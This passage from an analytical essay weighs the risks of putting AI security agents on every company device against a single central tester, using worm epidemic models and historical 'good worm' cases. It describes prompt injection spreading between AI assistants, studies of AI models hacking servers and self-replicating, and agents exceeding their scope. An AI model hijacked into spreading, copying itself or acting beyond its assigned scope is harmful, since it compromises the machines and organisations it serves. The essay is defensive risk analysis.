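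The central alternative therefore does not remove the danger of a stolen control channel, and may not even reduce it much. A thief who can run any program on 10,000 laptops can send them his own attack agent. If the company has already installed a security agent on each laptop, he saves some effort and perhaps gains a collection of credentials and known weaknesses, and only that extra help is an argument against putting agents on every device.

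The central design has a clearer advantage when nobody has stolen the channel. An attack agent might take on a new task because an attacker planted instructions in text it reads, or because it came up with the task itself. A simple patch client does neither, since it doesn't read strangers' text and decide what to do next. The central design runs the attack agent on one machine instead of 10,000, so this can happen in only one place, and staff can switch that machine off between tests. Staff must guard it well, because it may hold a record of every weakness in the company.

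### Why Schneier can hope for self-healing networks

Schneier opposes good worms but hopes for networks in which AI agents find and patch flaws automatically. These positions are compatible because the two approaches differ in consent and control. In the version of this patching that Adkins, Evron and Schneier describe on Schneier on Security, an organisation repairs software that it runs itself. It can choose the agents, keep a record of what they change and stop them, whereas a worm gives a machine's owner none of these powers.

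The software vendor's consent remains doubtful. Adkins, Evron and Schneier note that when customers patch a product without its vendor's approval, this raises questions about liability, compatibility and whether the patch is correct. In his April 2026 essay on Schneier on Security, Schneier says licence agreements would have to change, which he considers a policy matter.

He reasoned the same way about automatic updates in 2003. He strongly recommended them for home users while predicting that someone would eventually use them to install malware. He accepted that risk because the alternative was computers that never got patched. He was informally comparing *q* × *L* with *B* − *b*, and the result of that comparison depends on the facts. A company with good patch management and a central tester has a much better alternative than a home user did in 2003, so it should demand more from an attack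 fleet before accepting the same kind of risk.

### The facts in dispute

Most of the disagreement comes down to these questions:

- **How much does the fleet add?** Its supporters need agents on the device to find many serious weaknesses that a central tester would miss. They also need AI-written patches to be reliable.
- **How fast would a turned fleet do damage?** If people can notice and stop it in time, *L* may be modest. If a broadcast finishes before anyone reacts, a kill switch is worth little.
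- **Can well-meaning authors predict what their programs will do?** Bontchev and Schneier think self-spreading programs are especially hard to test. Supporters of a fleet can reply that theirs stays where they put it.
- **How often do outsiders capture a fleet, and can its owner take it back?** This decides whether the central alternative is much safer, because it has a control channel too.
- **Can hostile text reliably hijack an attack agent?** If so, the agent is in danger every time it examines a compromised machine.
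- **Do attack agents stay within scope when nobody interferes with them?** A fleet that exceeds its limits unprompted would be dangerous even with a perfectly secure control channel.
- **Can controls outside the model hold an attack agent without making it useless?** Matsuoka puts most of his trust in such controls, but a tester that may touch almost nothing will also find almost nothing.

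## How fast compromise would spread through a hijacked fleet

The time defenders would have to respond depends mainly on whether the hijacker holds the control channel or has to move from device to device. The mathematics of device-to-device spread comes from the study of epidemics. *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time* (Staniford, Paxson and Weaver, 2002) applied it to Code Red, a worm that attacked Microsoft web servers in July 2001.

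### A worm that searches at random

Each copy of Code Red picked internet addresses at random and tried to break into whatever it found there. Let *i* be the fraction of vulnerable machines that such a worm has already infected, and let β be the number of vulnerable machines that one copy finds per second. Early on, nearly every machine it finds is new. Later, a fraction *i* of them already have the worm, so only the remaining 1 − *i* count. The infected fraction therefore grows at the rate

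*di*/*dt* = β*i*(1 − *i*).

For a random search,

β = scan rate × vulnerable hosts ÷ addresses.

Weaver and Ellis simulated a race between two worms using 300,000 vulnerable hosts and worm copies that each tried 200 addresses a second. IPv4, the older internet address system, has 2³² addresses, or about 4.3 billion. With these values, β is about 0.014 per second, so each copy finds a victim roughly every 72 seconds. While the outbreak is small, it doubles every ln 2 ÷ β seconds, or about every 50 seconds.

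Under this equation, the worm spreads from one host to half the population in ln(299,999) ÷ β, or about 15 minutes. It reaches 99% five and a half minutes later.

Defenders would see little of the spread at first. After ten minutes the worm has infected 1.4% of the hosts, and in the next ten it infects nearly all the rest, so staff who stop it at ten minutes instead of twenty save almost the whole fleet.

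The equation fitted Code Red reasonably well. Staniford and colleagues estimated that each infected server found about 1.8 others per hour at the start, but only about 0.7 when the same worm became active again on 1 August. Because the code had not changed and β is proportional to the number of vulnerable hosts, they concluded that administrators had fixed slightly more than half of the vulnerable servers in the meantime.

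The formula also shows that a worm spreads faster when vulnerable machines make up a larger share of the addresses it scans. Suppose a company has 10,000 vulnerable laptops in a private range of 16.8 million addresses. If each infected laptop scanned 200 addresses a second, the number of infected laptops would double about every six seconds. If the laptops instead shared one local network under the newer IPv6 system, which gives such a network 2⁶⁴ addresses, doubling by random search would take about 200,000 years, so a worm would need another way to find its targets.

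### A ready list of targets

A list of targets solves that problem and removes the slow start. In the example with 300,000 hosts, the worm spends 11 of its first 15 minutes infecting the first 10,000, or only 3%. Staniford and colleagues warned that an attacker could avoid this by collecting 10,000 to 50,000 likely addresses beforehand. Each time the worm infected a machine on the list, it would give the new copy half of the remaining addresses so that the two copies did not try the same ones. They expected the worm to finish the list in a few seconds, even if only 10–20% of the listed machines were vulnerable.

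A worm that starts with 10,000 infected hosts reaches half of the 300,000 hosts in four minutes instead of 15. Staniford and colleagues found a similar effect in simulation, where a worm making 100 scans a second took a little under an hour to infect almost all of 300,000 machines. With a list of 10,000 addresses and a more efficient way of searching for the rest, it took about 15 minutes.

They also considered an attacker who had listed nearly every vulnerable server on the internet. If each copy infected ten others and divided the list among them, seven rounds would be enough to reach three million servers. They calculated that this would take less than thirty seconds.

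A fleet's console holds a complete list of this kind. A single hijacked agent may hold part of one if it keeps records of the machines it has tested. Staniford and colleagues saw the same weakness in file-sharing programs, where every computer runs the same software and knows the addresses of several others. A worm in such a network could follow ordinary connections without scanning. It would spread more slowly, but defenders would find it much harder to notice.

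### Broadcast through the control channel

With the control channel, the hijacker has no need to search. Suppose each agent asks the server for new instructions every *T* minutes, and the agents' check-in times are spread evenly. If the hijacker posts a command at time zero, the fraction of the fleet that has received it after *t* minutes is

*t* ÷ *T*,

until every agent has checked in. The table compares this with the worm from the earlier example.

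| Minutes since the start | Worm starting from one host | Worm starting from 10,000 hosts | Broadcast, hourly check-in | Broadcast, five-minute check-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.02% | 70% | 8% | 100% |
| 10 | 1.4% | 99% | 17% | 100% |
| 15 | 49% | nearly 100% | 25% | 100% |
| 20 | 98% | nearly 100% | 33% | 100% |

If agents check in with the server hourly, even the worm that starts from a single host overtakes a broadcast command after about 14 minutes. But many agents keep a connection to the server open, and a command can reach those in seconds.

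Broadcast is much more reliable, however, because it has no epidemic threshold and reaches a fully patched laptop as easily as a neglected one.

The check-in interval also determines how many devices a quick response can protect. If staff cut off the server after 20 minutes, a hijacker has reached a third of a fleet that checks in hourly and all of a fleet that checks in every five minutes. But a longer interval also delays urgent security fixes, which travel through the same channel. Staged updates, which go to a few devices first, make a similar tradeoff deliberately.

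### Spread from one agent to the next

A hijacker who has captured one agent but not the console has to spread from peer to peer, so the spread again depends on the reproduction number. In the random-search model, this number equals β multiplied by the average time an infected machine spends spreading the worm. With β at 0.014 per second, staff would have to clean each machine within about 72 seconds to bring it below one. No human team can do that, but automatic isolation might.

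Where agents compromise each other through messages or stolen passwords, a simpler formula is enough:

*R* = *k* × *p*.

Here *k* is the number of other machines that a compromised one gets to attack, and *p* is the chance that each attack succeeds. Segmentation reduces *k* by dividing a network so that machines in one part cannot freely reach those in another. For example, an agent that can reach 20 machines and succeeds against 10% of them has an *R* of 2. If firewalls leave only eight machines within reach, *R* falls to 0.8, and an outbreak stops after five machines on average, counting the first. But a better attack that succeeds 15% of the time would raise *R* to 1.2 with the same firewalls.

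Segmentation still limits the damage when *R* is above one, because an outbreak that cannot leave its segment can infect only the machines there. This protection is weaker if the agents share a message board. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* notes that when every agent reads every post, *k* equals the number of agents minus one. The paper calculates that even the most resistant model it considered would pass the threshold with more than ten agents on the board. If a fleet's agents pool their findings, an outbreak could therefore spread between segments even when the network is well divided.

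*AgentWorm* (2026) also accounts for compromised agents being cleaned. In its most pessimistic case, each compromised AI agent contacts five others per cycle and compromises them 84% of the time, while staff or software clean 5% of compromised agents per cycle. Cleaned agents can be compromised again. Under the paper's equations, this outbreak never ends and levels off with about 97% of agents compromised. To end it by cleaning alone, defenders would have to clean about 81% of compromised agents each cycle. The projections assume that every agent has the same number of contacts, so they are better for comparing defences than for predicting an outbreak.

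*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) measured the reproduction number in simulated workplaces and social groups. Each simulation had 30 people, each with an AI assistant, and the assistants could affect each other only through the files their users exchanged. The researchers planted malicious instructions in three files, used an outside service to help the instructions survive copying, and traced how they passed from one assistant to another. On average, each assistant infected early went on to infect between 1.3 and 2.1 others.

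Individual assistants varied widely around that average. Just over half of the infected assistants infected no others, while the most active fifth caused 69% of the transmissions. In an attack fleet, the most active spreaders might be agents on file servers or administrators' computers, so isolating a few such machines could reduce *R* more than modestly restricting every machine.

### Two groups that are safe only apart

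A fleet usually contains several kinds of device, and measuring each kind separately can make the fleet look safer than it is. Matsuoka shows this with two groups of agents. Networked agents can write to shared memory and send messages. Isolated agents cannot do this as freely, but they still read some of what the networked agents produce. Matsuoka chose the following numbers as illustrations, not measurements.

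| One compromised agent | Networked agents it compromises | Isolated agents it compromises |
|---|---|---|
| Networked | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| Isolated | 0.55 | 0.45 |

An outbreak would die out within either group alone, because the reproduction number there is below one, but it grows when it can spread between the groups. Suppose it starts with one networked agent. Spread among networked agents brings the total to four on average. Each of those compromises 0.40 isolated agents, making 1.6, and further spread among isolated agents raises this to about 2.9. Each of those compromises 0.55 networked agents, so the original case leads to about 1.6 new networked cases through the isolated group.

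The combined reproduction number is the largest eigenvalue of the table, treated as a matrix. If the entries are *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* in the bottom row, it is

*R* = ½ × [*a* + *d* + √((*a* − *d*)² + 4*bc*)],

which comes to 1.092. When *a* and *d* are both below one, the two groups together sustain an outbreak if

*bc* > (1 − *a*)(1 − *d*).

In this case *bc* is 0.22 and the right side is 0.1375.

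Matsuoka then assumes a set of controls: less messaging between agents, quarantine for imported material, settings that agents cannot change, and faster removal of compromised agents. These reduce every entry in the table and lower the combined number to 0.381. A narrower measure could also work. Under the inequality, the outbreak would die out if each networked agent compromised fewer than 0.25 isolated agents instead of 0.40, even with the other three entries unchanged. A company with limited time should therefore look for the connection between groups that is easiest to restrict.

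None of this would stop a broadcast. Matsuoka treats a common software release or broadcast as entering from outside the matrix, so a fleet with a combined number of 0.381 could still lose every device to one malicious update.

### What an attacker can do without a fleet

How much a hijacked fleet would help an attacker also depends on how fast the attack could spread without it. The fullest measurement of that speed comes from an experimental worm that Guan and colleagues built. They released it 15 times, for seven days each, on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines. The machines ran various versions of Linux and Windows and imitated servers, workstations and small devices such as cameras and printers. Each had at least one planted weakness, such as outdated software or a default password.

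An AI model published in 2025 directed the worm. Anyone can download the model and run it on a single powerful graphics processor (GPU). Each copy of the worm looked for machines, chose one, tried to break in and gain administrator rights, and then copied itself there. The copies reserved targets so that no two attacked the same machine at once, and they shared the passwords they found. Copies on machines without a GPU sent their queries to a model running elsewhere.

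On average the worm gained administrator rights on 23.1 machines, or 70% of the network, and installed working copies on 20.4, or 62%. It took about five days to reach half the network. The longest chains of copies, each copy made by the one before, had seven generations.

Breaking in was the hardest stage. The worm correctly identified a machine's weakness in 82% of attempts, but only 44% of exploitation attempts succeeded. Once it had control of a machine, it installed a working copy 88% of the time, using tools that the researchers had written for that purpose. In about two thirds of the exploitation failures, the worm had chosen a suitable method but its attack code contained an error, such as a misplaced quotation mark. Repeated attempts made up for many of these failures, since other copies of the worm could attack the same machine later.

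Some features of the experiment made spreading easier than it would be in a company:

- Every machine could reach every other, so there was no segmentation.
- Every machine had a weakness, whereas a real network also contains well-maintained machines.
- There was no antivirus program or endpoint sensor on any machine, and nobody tried to stop the worm.
- A shared pool of GPUs ran the AI model for all the copies. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made the worm faster than one that had to find its own computing power.

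The researchers tested the last point separately by giving machines their own GPUs. The worm set up both the model and a working copy of itself in 22 of 32 attempts (about 69%).

Spreading was also harder because the researchers left out any means of hiding and used a small model that was already old. More capable models do much better at related tasks. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) told AI models to break into a deliberately vulnerable server and set up a working copy of an AI model there. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6% of the attempts it did not refuse. Claude Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded in 81%. Both installed a smaller, downloadable model because they had no access to their own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

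One downloadable model copied itself in 33% of attempts. In a separate demonstration, it spread through three servers in different countries in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with each new copy attacking the next server. These servers had easily exploited weaknesses and no defences, and the model already knew where to find each one. Even so, the result is a reason not to rely for long on the five days that Guan and colleagues measured.

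### What a hijacked fleet would save the attacker

The experiments give some idea of which parts of an attack are difficult, and therefore of what a hijacked attack fleet would be worth.

| What the attacker needs | How hard it was in the experiments | What the fleet would supply |
|---|---|---|
| Control of a device | 44% of exploitation attempts succeeded for Guan and colleagues | Control of the fleet's own devices, but no others |
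| Passwords for other machines | Depended on what the worm had already found elsewhere | Any passwords the agents have collected and kept |
| A working AI model | One model in the tests by Air and colleagues gained full control in 64% of runs but made a working copy in only 19% | A model on each device, or access to one that runs elsewhere |
| Computing power | The worm needed a GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory | Very little on ordinary laptops |

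A hijacker saves the most time when taking control of devices. If he has the console and agents check in hourly, he reaches half the fleet in 30 minutes, while the worm took five days to reach half of 33 machines. But someone who captured the company's ordinary management software could reach half the fleet just as quickly. An attack fleet makes a large difference to this stage only if it controls devices that the existing console does not manage, or if its console is easier to capture.

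Access to passwords is a more distinctive advantage of a hijacked fleet. In the experiment by Guan and colleagues, the worm could get into some machines only with passwords it had found on others. An attack agent also searches for passwords as part of its normal work. If it keeps what it finds, the hijacker gets months of results on the first day. If it reports each password and then deletes it, the hijacker has to repeat the search, though the agent is a good tool for that.

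How much a hijacker gains from a model that is already installed depends on where he runs it. Suppose he wants to put a 50-gigabyte model on 10,000 laptops through a connection that carries ten gigabits a second. The transfer would take more than four days and be easy to notice. A model already on every laptop would avoid this transfer, if the laptops were powerful enough to run it. But he could also do without a model on every laptop by having a few powerful machines direct the rest, as the worm did.

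If the agents instead use a model on the vendor's servers, the hijacker gets a better model, but the vendor can cut him off. He may then be able to steal access to another model. Poireault (2026), in *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks*, describes an attack agent that looks for other people's AI services on the internet and uses them without paying. Symantec, a security company, captured the agent's instructions with a decoy service in the summer of 2026. The case shows that attackers are already trying to steal the model access and computing power that a fleet would provide, but it doesn't show how well the agent's attacks work, because the decoy did not run its tools.

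Even with a fleet to exploit, the attacker still has to capture the console or a first agent. To go beyond the fleet, he has to break into machines that have no agent, where his chance of success may be no better than the worm's. He also has to avoid the company's other defences, although staff who are used to seeing attack agents at work may be slower to recognise a real attack.

An attacker who hijacks the agent on one laptop therefore gains more from the fleet than one who could have captured the ordinary management console anyway. Without the agent, the first attacker might have had only an ordinary user's access to that laptop.

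### Where the models go wrong

The epidemic equation predicts exponential growth at the start, but the worm that Guan and colleagues built spread at a roughly constant rate, which makes it very hard to extend their result to a larger network. The worm reached half of the 33 machines in about five days, or a little over three machines a day. At that rate, it would take about eight years to reach 10,000 machines. If it had instead grown exponentially over those five days, doubling about every 30 hours, and continued at that pace, it would reach 10,000 machines in about 16 days. Neither figure is a forecast, but they show how much an estimate for a larger network depends on the type of growth assumed.

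Linear growth can have several causes. The first version of Code Red grew linearly because a programming mistake made every copy try the same addresses. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, the rate at which people exchanged files limited the spread. For the worm, a likely cause is the shared pool of GPUs, since more copies did not bring more computing power. A worm that captured a new GPU with every few machines might grow faster.

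The equation for random search and the formula for broadcast also assume that every machine is always on, which introduces another error. If 30% of laptops are off when the hijacker broadcasts his command, it reaches only 70% of them at first. The rest receive it when their owners next switch them on, unless staff have removed it from the server by then. An attack on a Friday evening might do much of its damage on Monday morning, which would give staff a chance to prevent that damage over the weekend.

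The basic equation leaves out how people respond during an outbreak. Their response makes little difference if the worm is fast enough. Healey recalls that SQL Slammer infected essentially every vulnerable machine in less than ten minutes. Patching is far too slow to stop such a worm; he reports that organisations take 243 days on average to patch a flaw. If a worm needs five days to spread, a competent team could find it and disconnect the affected machines. Defenders will have less time to do this as AI models become faster and cheaper to run.

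The models also usually assume that each attack succeeds or fails independently, which is doubtful for a fleet in which every agent runs the same AI model. Suppose a compromised agent sends malicious text to 1.5 others on average, and such text works half the time. The reproduction number appears to be 0.75, low enough for the attack to die out. But if the agents are identical, half of all malicious texts may work on every agent and the other half on none. Once an attacker finds a text that works, the reproduction number is 1.5. For the same reason, a vendor can't calculate the reproduction number for a customer's fleet from a test that attacks one agent at a time. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) argues that it has to be estimated for each deployment.

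### How to measure the added risk

The best measurement would compare the same attacker on the same network with and without the fleet. Researchers could build an isolated copy of a company's network, including its firewalls, sensors and some well-maintained machines. One version would have only ordinary security and management software. Another would add a central tester, and a third would have an attack agent on every device. Some runs would start with a stolen console and others with one hijacked laptop, and a security team would try to stop the attack in every run.

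The researchers would need to record which machine compromised which, as *Share-Borne AI Virus* did, and calculate the reproduction number from the machines infected early. An average over the whole outbreak would not show how fast it spread at first, because any outbreak that begins with one machine and then ends has an average below one. In the experiment by Guan and colleagues, for example, one starting copy led to 20.4 others, so the average copy produced 20.4 ÷ 21.4, or about 0.95. Separate counts for laptops, servers and other groups would also provide measured values for a table like Matsuoka's.

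The most useful result would be the number of machines outside the management console's control that the attacker reached before the security team stopped him, because he could have reached the others through the console anyway. If that number is about the same in all three versions, putting attack agents on every device has added little danger. If it is much higher in the third version, the company can weigh that damage against the extra weaknesses that the agents find.

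## Whether well-meant worms stayed under control

A fleet can also do damage without being hijacked, if its developers fail to predict how it will behave. Well-meant worms have the longest record of this kind of failure. Most of them broke into other people's machines, which a company's own fleet would not need to do, but one of the earliest failures involved a worm that ran with permission in its developers' own laboratory.

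### The Xerox worms

*The "Worm" Programs* (Shoch and Hupp, 1982) describes experiments at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, where more than 100 computers called Altos shared a network and often sat idle at night. Each worm ran on several idle machines at once, with a copy of the same program, called a segment, on each. The segments regularly reported to each other, and if one stopped reporting, the others started a replacement on another idle machine. One worm displayed a cartoon of the day on screens around the building, and another woke people up by telephone.

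Nobody could force an Alto to restart over the network, so a worm segment had to check that a machine was idle, and the program loaded only if the machine accepted the request. Shoch and Hupp also left out the software for writing to a local disk, so a worm could not damage a disk that someone had left in a machine.

One night Shoch and Hupp left a small worm running on a few Alto computers. By morning, dozens of machines had crashed. When someone restarted a machine, the worm soon loaded its program onto it and crashed it again. Shoch and Hupp suspected that a copy of the program had become corrupted as it moved between machines. Because the corrupted copy could not start properly, the worm never had enough running copies and kept looking for more machines. Some of the computers were in locked rooms, where nobody could switch them off.

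The researchers had worried about something like this and had built in an emergency stop. They sent a message telling every segment to halt, and all of them did. But this left 100 crashed Altos around the building, and someone had to go to each one because they could not restart over the network.

Worms also grew out of control when the network failed. If a two-segment worm lost the connection between its segments, each segment started a replacement for the other, as if the other had stopped running, so there were two worms when the connection came back.

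Shoch and Hupp made their worms more stable by having the segments exchange more information. A segment that repeatedly had trouble receiving messages from the others shut itself down. They also wrote a "worm watcher", a separate program that could shrink or stop any worm that grew past a set limit. After the test period, the worms ran flawlessly, some for weeks and one for over a month.

This is the closest historical case to an authorised fleet, and it is partly encouraging. The researchers controlled the environment, had their colleagues' cooperation and eventually brought the worms under control. But they discovered the fault when it crashed most of the computers in the laboratory. This was merely embarrassing because the machines were idle at night. A similar failure on 10,000 laptops during a working day would be a disaster.

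### What Welchia repaired and what it missed

On 16 July 2003, Microsoft announced a flaw in Windows that let an attacker run any program on a machine over the network. The Blaster worm began to exploit it on 11 August, and Welchia appeared a week later. *Nachi to the Rescue?* (Griffith, 2004), which uses another name for Welchia, reports that after Welchia broke into a machine, it stopped Blaster and deleted Blaster's file. If Microsoft's patch was missing, Welchia tried to download and install it. Then it began to search for more machines.

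Welchia's repair had large gaps. It removed only the original Blaster, although two variants were already circulating. It tried to install the patch only on systems set to English, Chinese, Japanese or Korean. It could also enter through a flaw in Microsoft's web server software, but it did not patch that flaw. Welchia could therefore infect a web server set to German without repairing it.

Welchia's author planned for its removal. The worm contained a message that it would remove itself in 2004, and it checked the date when it started. But Griffith found that it removed itself only if the year was exactly 2004, so a machine that stayed off throughout 2004 and started again in 2005 would have run the worm as before. The removal also left behind a file-transfer program that Welchia had installed.

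### Why Welchia clogged networks

Before attacking an address, Welchia sent a ping, a short message used to check whether a machine is there. One of its four search methods pinged all 65,536 addresses in the block around the infected machine. If 1,000 machines in one block were infected, they would send about 65 million pings this way, although one machine could have checked the same addresses alone.

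Blaster strained networks much less than Welchia did. Weaver and Ellis explain that Blaster made ordinary connections at a low rate, while Welchia's faulty scanner sent pings at a high rate and did not slow down when the network became congested. The repairs added to the traffic. Time's *Attack Of The World Wide Worms* reported that too many PCs downloading the patch at once could bring down their network, especially in large companies.

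Welchia infected the unclassified part of the US Navy Marine Corps Intranet on 18 August, the day the worm appeared. *Navy investigates NMCI's Welchia outbreak* (French, 2003) reported that this was the network's first infection since users began joining in 2001.

Accounts of the damage Welchia did to the Navy Marine Corps Intranet differ. In a mailing-list post titled *Re: msblast.d and a review of defensive worms*, Weaver (2003) cited a report that three quarters of the network was unusable. Route Fifty's *Navy fences in Welchia worm* (2003) said the worm had crippled service to thousands of users. According to Nextgov's *Virus hits Navy Marine Corps Intranet* (2003), the contractor that ran the network described "intermittent problems" in reaching outside networks and said the intranet had not fully crashed. However, callers to the network's hotline heard a recorded warning of trouble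 with email, the web and shared drives across the whole enterprise. The Navy told IT World Canada that earlier statements about the network going offline were inaccurate.

Even the mildest of these accounts describes a serious disruption. Route Fifty's *Welchia worm slows Navy's net to a crawl* (2003) reports that the Navy had moved 96,815 users onto the intranet by then, and that staff contained the worm less than two days after it struck. The Marine Corps escaped because it was still using its older network, a small example of the protection that Geer and colleagues expected from diversity.

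### Was Welchia well meant?

Weaver and Ellis doubt that Welchia was well-meant. They say it opened a backdoor on the machines it entered and patched them to avoid infecting them twice and to remove a competitor that made them unstable. This would be normal criminal behaviour, since attackers often close the hole they came through to keep others out.

Griffith treats the Welchia worm as a misguided attempt to help. He counts two new holes on each infected machine, but his description suggests that both existed to help the worm spread. One was the port that newly attacked machines connected back to, and the other was the program that sent them a copy of the worm.

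The expiry date is better evidence of intent than the message, because a criminal who wanted to keep the machines would be unlikely to give them up within five months. Good intentions therefore seem somewhat more likely, although the date could have been meant to limit police attention. The worm would have congested the Navy's network just as much either way.

### Other repair worms, and Blaster a year later

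Programs that hunt other programs are older than Welchia. In the early 1970s, a program called Creeper moved between computers on the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, and another called Reaper followed it and tried to log out its copies, as Shoch and Hupp recount. In 2001, the Cheese worm tried to repair Linux machines that the Li0n worm had infected, and Code Blue tried to protect web servers from Code Red, according to *Security Experts Decry Good Worm* (Fisher, 2003). Weaver and Ellis add that someone wrote Code Green, allegedly to clean up an infection, and that someone released the Anti-Santy worm. Vigilantes later tried similar things on home routers and cameras.

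None of this eliminated Blaster. In August and September 2004, sensors monitoring about 1/256 of the internet's addresses still detected Blaster probes from more than 200,000 addresses. Some machines changed address and were counted more than once, but the probes came from about 90,000 separate local networks. The daily peak had fallen from roughly 106,000 addresses to 4,100. Almost three quarters of the local networks that had Blaster in 2004 did not appear in the 2003 data, so the worm was apparently infecting new machines as people cleaned or retired the old ones.

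Blaster had no expiry date, so its survival shows what could happen if the author of a well-meant worm forgot to include one or got the date check wrong, but not how long Welchia lasted. The author also wouldn't know how many copies remained. The sensors never detected more than 106,000 Blaster addresses in a day, yet Microsoft reported that its removal tool had helped to clean eight million computers in January 2004.

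### Racing a malicious worm

Even a good worm without faults may arrive too late. Weaver and Ellis simulated this with the 300,000 vulnerable hosts from the previous section. A malicious worm starts first. When it has infected a set fraction of the hosts, someone releases a good worm from one machine, and it spreads at the same speed. Whichever worm reaches a host first keeps it.

In 100 runs of the simulation, the white worm saved a median of less than 3% of the hosts when it started after the malicious worm had infected 0.01% of them. When it started at 0.1% or later, it had a negligible effect. If both worms started at the same moment, the white worm was expected to save half the hosts.

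At 0.01%, the malicious worm has 30 hosts and the white worm has one. Both grow at the same rate and run out of targets at the same time, so the ratio stays at about 30 to 1 and the white worm ends up with roughly 3%. A single copy may also, by chance, take a long time to find its first victims, which lowers the median to about 2.3%.

Luck matters even more when the two worms spread equally fast. If each starts from one machine, whichever infects the first few hosts tends to keep its lead, and every split of the hosts is about equally likely. The white worm saves half the hosts on average, but it might save 5% or 95% in any one outbreak.

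Other researchers have been more hopeful. Castaneda, Sezer and Xu (2004) proposed a method for turning a malicious worm into an anti-worm that disinfects machines carrying the original. They tested it in simulations based on Code Red, Blaster and Slammer, and reported that it could be effective, though with important limitations. In *On the Race of Worms, Alerts and Patches*, Vojnovic and Ganesh (2005) concluded that automatic patching could contain a worm, as long as something limits how fast the worm can scan.

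The disagreement arises mainly because the models give the defender different powers. Castaneda and colleagues let the anti-worm take back infected machines, while Weaver and Ellis do not. Vojnovic and Ganesh use dedicated servers instead of a counter-worm. These servers are already in place and spread an alert among themselves, and each supplies patches to the machines in its part of the network.

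The value of those servers is easy to see in a simplified model. Suppose each machine fetches patches at random times, at an average rate μ. The share of machines without the patch falls at least as fast as *e*^(−μ*t*), and the worm's growth slows with it. If β is again the rate at which one copy finds victims at the start, then

final infections ≤ initial infections × *e*^(β/μ).

This matches Vojnovic and Ganesh's finding that the number of infected machines grows roughly exponentially with the ratio of infection rate to patch rate. The table applies this formula and similar simple equations to the example with 300,000 hosts. In every row, the defence starts when the malicious worm has infected 30 hosts.

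| Defence | Can it take back infected machines? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| White worm from one host, same speed | No | Saves about 2% |
| White worm from one host, 40% faster | No | Saves about half |
| White worm from one host, same speed | Yes | Cleans every machine, but the malicious worm holds 70% at its peak |
| Patch servers, machines check every 5 minutes on average | No | At most about 2,000 infections, or 0.7% |
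| Patch servers, machines check every 10 minutes on average | No | At most about 130,000 infections, or 44% |

A white worm does far better if it can take machines back from the malicious worm, which in this example would hold each machine for only about four minutes on average. That might be acceptable if the malicious worm were only recruiting machines for a later attack, but four minutes is long enough to delete files.

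A white worm also probably could not take machines back in most cases. Weaver and Ellis point out that attackers commonly close the hole they used, and that infection by Slammer, or by Blaster on Windows 2000, itself made a machine invulnerable to the same attack. A white worm can't rely on being faster either, because a malicious author can copy any technique that speeds it up.

The result for patch servers is more convincing, but it assumes that somebody has recognised the attack and has a tested patch ready when only 30 machines have the worm. Weaver and Ellis report that the best worm detectors of the time raised about one false alarm a day. A defender would have to either release patches automatically and accept some unnecessary ones, or wait for a human to check and lose much of the advantage of acting early.

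A fleet of security agents already installed on devices is more like the patch servers than the white worm, because its agents are in place before the attack. These models therefore support using the fleet for automatic repair, but they don't support having its agents attack machines or copy themselves.

### Making worms more efficient

Microsoft researchers later studied how to reduce wasteful searching when information spreads between machines that find each other by random probing (Vojnović, Gupta and colleagues, 2008, *Sampling Strategies for Epidemic-Style Information Dissemination*). They showed that the best strategy is to probe the parts of the network where machines without the information are most densely packed. For instance, if all the machines sit in one tenth of the address space, searching only there takes one tenth as many probes.

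After *New Scientist* described the work as a way to build friendly worms, Microsoft added a notice to the paper saying that it was basic research and that there were no current plans to put it in products. Dark Reading's *A (Potentially) Bad Idea Is Resurrected At Microsoft* said such a worm might safely deliver tested patches on a company network of identically configured machines, but raised the possibility that it could also patch a visitor's laptop and crash it. A more efficient search would have reduced the congestion Welchia caused, but it wouldn't have established who owned the machines Welchia entered or whether the patch would work on them.

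In *Models and Analysis of Active Worm Defense*, Nicol and Liljenstam similarly say that defences which patch machines without the owner's knowledge raise legal and ethical questions on the open internet, but may have immediate uses on networks that one company or agency owns.

### Which failures a company's own fleet would inherit

Owning the network solves the problem of consent and so removes the main legal objection to good worms. Weaver and Ellis note that releasing one is a felony in the United States, and that a worm authorised by one government could still break another country's law if it crossed the border. That country might treat serious damage as an act of war.

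A company has the right to install agents only on its own machines. If an attack agent breaks into a visitor's laptop or a supplier's server, the company has the same legal problem as Welchia's author, although it may be able to show more easily that it meant no harm. A fleet of agents can therefore hit the wrong machines, as a worm can. Weaver and Ellis observe that a wrong entry in an ordinary scanner's target list affects only the machines that the entry covers, while a worm can spread the error much further. A fleet that doesn't copy itself falls somewhere in between, because the error stays within one list but every agent may act on it.

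A fleet can also overload a network, as the worms could, and might make the problem worse. If each of 10,000 agents checks all 65,536 addresses in a company's network every night, they send 655 million probes, while a central tester would send 65,536. Downloads can also cause congestion. If all 10,000 agents fetch a 500-megabyte update through a one-gigabit-per-second connection, they will fill it for about 11 hours.

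Shoch and Hupp had this problem on a smaller scale when 120 Altos finished a test and all tried to reload their usual program from one server. They solved it by making each machine wait a random time before reloading. A company can do the same, and can also divide the network among its agents so that they do not repeat each other's work. A competent vendor should be able to solve these ordinary engineering problems before release.

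Untested repairs are a harder problem. Welchia installed a patch that Microsoft had written, but Griffith warns that even this patch might have broken applications on some machines. Weaver and Ellis add that a repair may require a restart, and that restarting a critical system could do more damage than the infection. An AI agent that writes its own patches takes on both risks without Microsoft's testing. A company can reduce these risks by trying each patch on a few machines first, which a worm's author usually can't do.

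A company can recall an agent from its own devices more easily than anyone can recall a worm, but the Xerox failure shows that owning the machines isn't always enough. The stop message worked, but the machines stayed down. If a faulty agent crashes a laptop so badly that it can't start, the laptop can't receive the command to remove the agent. A company should therefore ask how many devices an agent could disable before anyone sends the stop command, and how many of those would need a visit from a technician.

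### What would settle whether the record applies

The historical record is a weak basis for estimating how often a fleet would fail, because it contains only a handful of cases and people were more likely to notice the worms that caused trouble. Only the Xerox worms ran with permission, and they were an experiment with new technology. They crashed the laboratory's computers one night, but their later success is just as relevant.

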